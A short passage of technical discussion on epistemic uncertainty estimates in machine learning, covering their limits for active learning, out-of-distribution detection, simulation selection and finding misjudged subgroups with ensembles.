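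Even a perfect estimate of epistemic uncertainty would not be the best score for every task. In a 2026 analysis cited by Wizgall and colleagues, Paplhám and colleagues show that the optimal rules for active learning and OOD detection generally differ from epistemic uncertainty scores. For example, in the wine test, methods with more accurate uncertainty on white wines were worse at finding the distance-matched red ones.

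El-Bachir and colleagues propose using their uncertainty estimates to choose which particle simulations to run next (active learning), but they leave this for future work. A test should compare how many simulations are needed to reach a given accuracy when they are chosen by posterior variance, by ensemble disagreement, and at random.

None of these scores reliably finds the misjudged subgroup. As with feature collapse, an ensemble helps only if some members keep the subgroup separate. If none do, only labeled examples from the subgroup will expose the error.
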